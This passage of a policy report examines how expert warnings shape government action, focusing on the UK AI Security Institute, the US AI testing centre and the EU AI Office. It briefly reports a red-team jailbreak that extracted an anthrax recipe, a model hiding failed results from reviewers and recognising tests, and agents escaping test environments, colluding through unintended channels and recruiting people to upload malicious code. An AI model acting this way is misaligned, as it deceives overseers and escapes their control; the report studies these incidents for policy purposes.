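The two cases suggest that a warning changes policy when a named person or department has a budget and a deadline for acting on it, and has less effect when nobody is accountable. A lead department is not enough, since pandemics had one too. After the flood study, Morley had publicly promised a strategy, and Defra had to justify its spending to the Treasury. Insurers also used the study in talks with the government about flood cover and investment. After Cygnus, few people outside central government knew enough to ask why work remained unfinished.

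A simpler explanation is that floods happen often and severe pandemics are rare. Floods in 1998, 2000 and 2007 reminded ministers of the danger, whereas officials could postpone pandemic planning for years without anyone noticing. Engineers and researchers who worked on flooding also welcomed the study, partly because a greater risk meant larger budgets for their work.

The flood record partly supports both explanations. The 2005 strategy came before the 2007 floods, so the government did not need a new disaster to change its approach. But the large increase in funding came after those floods, and Defra's responsibility for flooding did not prevent the later cuts. Giving a department clear responsibility may be enough to produce a plan, but funding seems to depend more on recent damage.

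Brexit planning counts against the idea that governments neglect rare risks. British officials gave the risk of leaving the European Union without an agreement priority over pandemics, although they had no earlier case to remember. A no-deal exit had a fixed date, and ministers knew the public would blame them for any shortages. It was also much more likely than a pandemic to happen soon, so the comparison can't show whether the deadline or the high probability made officials prioritise it.

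The years since Covid-19 can't yet settle the question, because the government has a recent disaster and a public list of tasks prompting it to act. A better test will come as memories of the pandemic fade. The Inquiry recommended a pandemic exercise at least every three years, which would make the next one due by 2028. The government agreed to regular exercises but said it must balance them against rehearsing for other emergencies. If ministers postpone the next one and nobody makes them explain why, the new arrangements will have repeated the failure that followed Cygnus.

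## The UK AI Security Institute

Most scientific advisers rely on other people's research, but an AI safety institute runs its own tests on advanced AI models. The companies that build the models know the most about them but also profit from selling them, so ministers need another way to find out what the models can do.

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in 2023, following commitments at an AI summit at Bletchley Park. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that it was the first body of its kind in the world. UK government officials argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments could not make effective policy on AI until they understood it better. They wanted the institute to inform policy in Britain and abroad, and to develop technical tools that regulators could use.

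In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He could announce the change at a conference because the institute is part of a government department and was not set up by an act of Parliament.

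The AI Security Institute's technical team had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 specialists by October 2026. But the institute has no power to demand a model from a company or to stop a release.

### What a test produces

Some tests measure how well a model's safeguards work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes an attempt to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused at first. The institute's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts. The chatbot eventually supplied a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe.

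The developer can use a result like this immediately to try to block the method, but it is less useful to a minister, who also needs to know how much skill the attack took and whether a novice could follow the same steps.

Other tests measure what a model can do. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks and found it among the strongest models it had examined. It was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks in full. The institute can also measure trends by repeating such tests on successive models. In May it reported that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend.

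The institute also examines whether models behave as their developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the institute's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When reviewing transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering). It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which makes the other figures harder to interpret because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

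The institute gives developers its results so that they can fix problems before release. It also advises ministers, works with the National Cyber Security Centre and publishes some of its findings. Parliament has had more difficulty getting a response. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026. In September its chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had only just replied. The institute had offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting, but its officials gave evidence to the committee on 13 October.

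Even a clear result does not settle what a minister should do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds as the first gap in British policy. That gap is hard to fill scientifically. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The institute's findings often reach people who are not facing the well-defined decision that Weiss considered necessary for direct influence.

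### The international network

Several governments founded similar institutes after Britain did, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they agreed to form a network. According to Longterm Wiki, the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It lets institutes cooperate on research and compare methods, but it can't order a member to test a model or a company to provide one. Members also make separate agreements with each other, such as the British institute's partnership with Canada's.

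The network has not produced a standard test. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, institutes and regulators in different countries use different tests, and some critics say the tests therefore cannot show whether a model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its tests differed from those of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their complaint is reasonable, although different tests may catch different problems. Without a standard test, a company that dislikes one institute's finding has an easy reason to prefer another's.

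### Access by agreement

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. In 2024 the Commons science committee reported that some developers had not given the institute access before release, contrary to an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that the committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

The institute's access to models then improved. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described working with the British and American institutes to test and strengthen the companies' safeguards. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the British institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models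 before their release.

In the same exchange, a member of the Lords pointed out how easily a foreign government could interfere. The member said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A company's promise is less reliable if its own government can override it.

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. In that reply, the Cabinet Office did not deny the report.

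A month later, the minister told Parliament that access had continued, and that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The institute was by then testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was a success, but because access was voluntary, ministers and officials had to negotiate for something a regulator could have required, and the companies could reopen the matter with their next model.

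### After the summer's incidents

Narayan's statement of 7 September covered several cases in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported such incidents. In one case, agents exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unintended channel for several days. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

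Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents arose in testing or development and that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. After detecting its incident, it stopped all related work, investigated, published the results, and began adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet use. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but the incident was awkward for a body that advises others on how to control AI.

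The government responded mainly by preparing for attacks and accidents. It committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving agents. It also said it would consider stronger protections in the official guidance and codes that organisations use to manage cyber risk, and that the institute would supply evidence for this work. The institute therefore had a definite role in the response, but the incidents had put the subject on the agenda.

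Ministers had not ruled out stronger measures. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On 12 October the minister told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The government would extend a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' software. It would also plan with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre how to respond if agents caused serious harm.

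The October statement also mentioned an AI taskforce that reported directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Its chair was Lord Vallance, who had been Government Chief Scientific Adviser during the pandemic. Burnham had therefore taken a direct role in AI policy weeks before he received the institute's letter.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The October plans included one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The government had designed it to protect essential services, but Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen it against AI. They wanted organisations to identify and report near misses as well as actual damage, and to share what they learned. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the risks include loss of control, where an AI system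 evades human oversight. Ministers still had to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would carry out the measures.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the bill as of 30 November. The bill would toughen the rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that neglected their security would face larger fines. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether its own services should be covered. None of these duties would give the institute a right to test a model. The bill had not become law by early December.

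Including loss of control in a cyber security regime would fit the advice of the institute, which had warned publicly that the worst case could be "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a member of the Lords quoting that warning, and a minister replying that the government took the institute's research very seriously. The same peer also quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on AI systems that might evade human control, so the institute was not the only respectable source of the idea. By October, ministers had also seen agents escape from tests. The institute probably helped to define the problem, but the evidence does not connect it to a particular provision of the bill.

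### The letter of 29 November

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) deals mainly with companies using AI to build their next models. In the extreme form, recursive self-improvement, AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The directors said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

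According to Faisal, the letter gives two figures for how far AI development has already been automated. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The directors argued that AI systems could take over more of the work of building AI just as people became less able to monitor them. They knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

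The institute's independence is also limited here. It can test whether a model hides failed results because it can run the model. But the speedup in research happens inside the companies, so the institute had to rely on their numbers for a central part of its warning. Even when companies grant access to finished models, that access doesn't let the institute measure the speedup itself.

Burnham answered the next day before the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows Burnham reading out two passages, including the directors' main conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham then set out four principles, which the official announcement calls guardrails:

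- People must be able to control AI, see when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI must serve the public good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

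Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, and proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Other countries would be able to use the institute's expertise, and the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

### Did the letter change the government's course?

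The letter came one day before the announcement. Officials are unlikely to have devised a cabinet committee, four principles and a named international agreement in that time. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and told the committee that "considerable advice" had gone into the statement. The institute may have given some of that advice in person, since the official announcement mentions conversations with it over the preceding days. If so, the letter recorded advice that Burnham had already heard.

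The way the government released the letter supports this reading. Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and on the afternoon of the hearing the Prime Minister's Office posted its announcement at 3.14 and the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) ten minutes later. The prime minister used the letter to publicly justify a change of policy, which Weiss would have called tactical use. Such use does not make the advice unimportant, because publication let anyone compare the warning with the response. By contrast, the government kept SAGE's advice private for the first months of the pandemic.

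The match in content is uneven. The directors' warning about oversight reappears clearly in the principle that people must remain in control, but the passages Burnham read out describe a danger without proposing a cabinet committee or a compact. The principles on incident reporting and independent verification closely match two of the gaps identified in *Guardrails for growth*, which had come out less than two weeks earlier. Byrne, whose committee wrote the report, told Burnham that the principles echoed it, which is a fair comparison even though Byrne had an obvious interest in making it.

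The prime minister, Burnham, said the intervention had "come from the AI Security Institute", but also from talks with other leaders and with the companies, some of which had said that governments needed to act. Burnham, a Labour politician, praised the Conservative Sunak for founding the institute and called it a global asset. Because this praise brought no party advantage, it is good evidence that Burnham valued the institute, but not that Burnham would have acted differently without the letter.

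The government had many other reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the prime minister's statement that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 28 November Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. Former employees of AI companies had given Byrne's committee alarming evidence in October. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for immediate government action, mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress.

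These causes explain different parts of the response. The attack on the department readily explains the urgent review of government cyber defences Burnham ordered the same day. The G20 plan was already under way. The institute's contribution is easier to see in the argument about recursive self-improvement, but the companies' leaders knew at least as much about it and could have raised it themselves.

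The institute could still add credibility that the companies could not. Ministers have reason to be wary when the head of an AI company describes its products as dangerously powerful, because the claim may also impress investors or encourage rules that suit the company. A warning from the government's own scientists is easier to trust and to repeat in Parliament, as Burnham did almost word for word.

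The case for indirect influence is therefore good. The prime minister used the institute's assessment to explain the problem publicly. As recently as June, a minister had told the Lords that most AI systems should be regulated when people use them (Parallel Parliament, 2026), whereas Burnham now concentrated on how companies develop them. But the institute had warned about loss of control well before June, and policy changed only after a summer of incidents. Its advice probably would not have been persuasive without those events.

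Direct influence is unproven. The cabinet committee is the only part of the response that changed how the government works, and nothing specific in the letter explains it. The compact is still a proposal, and the guardrails do not bind companies. The institute is due to publish standards before the Miami meeting, and these will be a better test. If an unusual requirement from them appears in the compact in 2027, its origin should be fairly easy to trace.

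### Should the institute have legal powers?

*Guardrails for growth* calls the institute's work invaluable but argues that the country relies too heavily on goodwill. Two of the ten gaps it lists concern the institute most directly. Britain has no statutory powers to obtain access to models, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt their deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

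Under voluntary access, the company decides whether its controls are adequate, so ministers could do little in such a disagreement except appeal to the company. Narayan did this in October, telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

The committee wants legislation aimed at known risks and thinks a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm may also be necessary. It presents these as parts of a larger system, with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. A minister or a regulator could therefore hold the power to stop a release, while the institute continued to provide the evidence.

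Ministers had so far defended the existing arrangement. When a member of the Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding functions, the government replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). On this view, the institute helps regulators by understanding models in depth before companies release them. Regulating at the point of use works best for harms that arise in a particular use, such as bias in a recruitment tool. It is much less suitable for a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, as several did in the summer of 2026.

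The more practical objection is that regulation could delay or reduce access to models. *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If Britain required companies to submit models for testing, a company could release its models there later than elsewhere, or not at all. British businesses would lose useful tools, and the institute might receive a model only after people in other countries had started using it.

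Compulsion could also damage the cooperation that makes testing worthwhile. Developers can now give the institute deep access to their systems, and their engineers can explain how the safeguards work. A company that feared a ban might provide only what the law required and have its lawyers answer every question. Testers would then probably miss more flaws because they would know less about the systems.

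This objection is stronger against a power to stop releases than against a right to see models. A company has much less to fear from a test if a separate authority has to justify any restriction afterwards. The objection also depends on voluntary access being reliable enough to be worth protecting, and the record since 2024 is mixed. Companies are most likely to refuse when a model is commercially sensitive or its results might be embarrassing, which is when an outside test would be most useful. But companies also have a reason to cooperate, because the institute finds flaws they would rather fix before release.

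Nobody can tell from British experience alone how companies would respond to a legal demand, because Britain has never made one. The EU's experience will be better evidence, because its AI Office has legal powers over many of the same companies. Prime Minister Burnham has so far used only persuasion. On 30 November he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

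## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has a counterpart to the British institute. The American centre also depends on voluntary access to the companies' models, but it has much less money, and in 2026 the White House made its main decisions about those models largely without it.

### One centre, three names

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute. According to NIST, the institute's early work included draft guidelines and a test of a model before its release, run jointly with the British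 institute.

President Trump's administration kept the institute but gave it a different purpose. An early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025). The final version dropped the word "safety". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said in the Commerce Department's announcement that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

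Under the new task list, the centre became the AI industry's main contact in government. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, but it would concentrate on "demonstrable" dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' AI systems and help protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation. That last task fits badly with testing, because the same staff now have to look for faults in American products and defend them abroad.

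By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, but Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" replacing "AI".

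No act of Congress sets out the centre's tasks, so an administration can rename the centre or change its purpose without asking Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out that neither federal officials nor AI companies have a legal duty to listen to the centre.

### Money and directors

Congress provided up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the centre's, because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the centre's total. Both comparisons imply that the British institute has between $80 million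 and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

The centre is capable, so its problem lies elsewhere. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended, and many people in Washington rate its technical staff among the best in the government. OpenAI has urged policy makers to give the centre more money and support.

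In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the centre's director but lasted only four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. Transformer reports that the White House intervened to remove Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have acted on White House orders.

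The replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started that job three weeks earlier, also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

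### The halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The centre's task list puts it in charge only of unclassified evaluations, so it was formally a poor fit for this work.

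A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats this report and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the models and how much the public should see. In May, the Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

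The first objection from Congress came from Senator Budd, a Republican like the president. In *CAISI Letter*, addressed to two White House officials and dated 26 June, Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

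On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a longer list of questions and requested answers by 1 September. In *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Khanna (2026) asked why the government had removed both directors, taken down the testing agreements and blocked the reports, and how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models while the centre had no permanent head. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study them and to publish "as appropriate".

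NIST published some of the centre's research after the order to pause, so the Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint study, with the British institute, of a third, Kimi K3. It also published guidance in October. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what its users could do without it.

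The pause therefore seems to apply mainly to reports on American models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model hacks could help criminals. But American companies make the most capable models, so members of Congress would need these reports to check the companies' claims.

### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The executive order also called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval. If a model crosses the classified threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

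On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. The tests examine whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House did not release the framework, explain how it would score models or give a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

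Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The government's reason for hiding the starting date or the general rules is less clear. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that praises the framework has submitted a model, or what would happen if the model did badly.

Reports in July suggested that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. If it does, its influence may grow, but outsiders will find that influence hard to see.

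### Answering to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) dates the force's creation to just after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies.

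Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Their fear has some basis, because the White House reportedly removed a director in April and stopped reports in June, before the new arrangement existed. An informal arrangement is also harder to check, because if a report is suppressed, there may be no written instruction for Congress to request.

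But the centre never had much independence to lose. Its parent department answers to the president, and the staff have no legal protection for their findings. Supporters of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

British experience supports part of this argument. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to Transformer, the institute's close links with government help to explain its greater influence. But the institute has kept publishing findings on the leading American models, and its closeness to the prime minister is less worrying when outsiders can compare its advice with the government's decisions.

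White House attention is less likely to bring the centre more money, because Congress sets the budget. A president who valued the centre could ask for more, but legislators of both parties already want to increase its funding, so the request may add little.

### Did testing change a decision?

The centre had its best opportunity for direct influence in the summer of 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre appears to have tested one of the models a few days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and someone had briefed Fall on its abilities, so the timing is consistent with the centre having influenced the decision.

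The other checks are evidence against the centre's influence. Nobody has identified a finding from its tests that explains the form of the restriction. According to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence, and the outcome came from a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but the treasury secretary and the chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. That struggle is enough to explain both the ban and its reversal. The centre also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

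Testing can also lead a company to fix a model without any decision by ministers or presidents. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described work on safeguards that is fairly good evidence of this direct influence, although it is hard to separate the American testers' contribution from that of the British. The evidence for the American centre's influence is weaker in 2026. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The companies may have left out some of the centre's findings, but they had no obvious reason to credit one government and not the other.

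Federal purchasing gives the centre another route to influence. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to support the evaluation of AI products for USAi, a platform for federal agencies. The government is a large customer, so a bad result could cost a company money even though the centre cannot punish anyone. But a test would count as influence only if it changed what the government bought or the terms of the purchase, and the agreement alone is not evidence that this has happened.

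The centre's public work on Chinese models is easier to follow. It published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In July 2026, the centre and the British institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and the GLM models, and the centre assessed GLM-5.2 only after its release. Such tests are too late to stop a release, but they can still warn buyers and lawmakers.

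Lawmakers from both parties have used the centre's reports. Budd used the DeepSeek findings to argue for the centre's work, and Khanna used those on Kimi K3 to ask what the government would do about Chinese models. This is good evidence of indirect influence on the debate, but it doesn't show direct influence on policy towards China, because the administration already saw Chinese AI as a threat and had told the centre to look for faults in Chinese models. The evidence would be much stronger if the centre had found a Chinese model safe and the government had then loosened a rule.

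The October 2026 guidance may matter more in the long run. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents, especially unreleased models and those with weaker safeguards. NIST issued them with CISA and in collaboration with the NSA. Agents had escaped from tests over the summer, which probably explains why the government acted. The centre could still claim influence over how companies respond to incidents if they adopt a practice from the list that they did not use before.

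### Outside assessors and a law

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to the executive order. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

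It first proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

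Both ideas would keep the tests secret while letting more people check the process. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who checks one of its own agencies. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Neither proposal would change the testing centre's own position much.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill a week after its introduction by 29 votes to 0. It would establish the centre in law, authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have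 more powers.

Some members wanted more money. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported amendments to raise the amount and thought even the higher amounts might be too low. A House rule blocked the amendments because a bill may not authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

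Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted the much larger Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for the centre. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bill would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish risk assessments and hire an outside auditor certified by the centre. This would give the centre some power over who may audit the companies, though the companies could still ignore an auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because of a clause limiting state AI laws. In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have reintroduced a separate bill that would also put the centre into law, according to Briefly's *Tech bills of the week* (2026).

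A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, and a more secure future might help it recruit staff. But the Office of Technology Assessment was also established by law, and Congress closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. A law that only authorises money would not guarantee that Congress provides it.

The centre's recent troubles have come from the White House, and Obernolte's smaller bill would address them only if it also limited the president's control. Unless the law forbade it, an administration could still replace the director after four days or hold back a report. A duty to publish findings within a set time, except for details that would help attackers, would probably protect the centre's influence better than another $10 million a year.

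## The EU AI Office: testing and advice joined to legal powers

The European Union's AI Office evaluates advanced AI models, as the British and American bodies do, but it can also make companies cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for those models' developers. This makes it the best available case for finding out what legal powers add to expert testing. But the powers took effect only on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has so far used only the mildest of them.

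### What the Office can demand

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Act, some models also pose systemic risk because they are very capable or have a large effect on the EU market. According to the European Commission, their developers must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

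These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028. The package did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three powers as increasingly severe steps, backed by fines.

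| Power | What the EU can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test the model, if necessary with access to its source code | The information received is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Make the developer comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
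| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access to a model or for giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be harmless. This is the main difference from Britain, where a company can decline a test without penalty.

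### From an expert's warning to a decision

The Act also created a scientific panel which, like the advisory bodies in other countries, cannot compel anyone to act. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes them as independent experts, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. They advise the Office on how to evaluate and classify models.

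The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk (Article 90). The Office then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can ask the developer for information.

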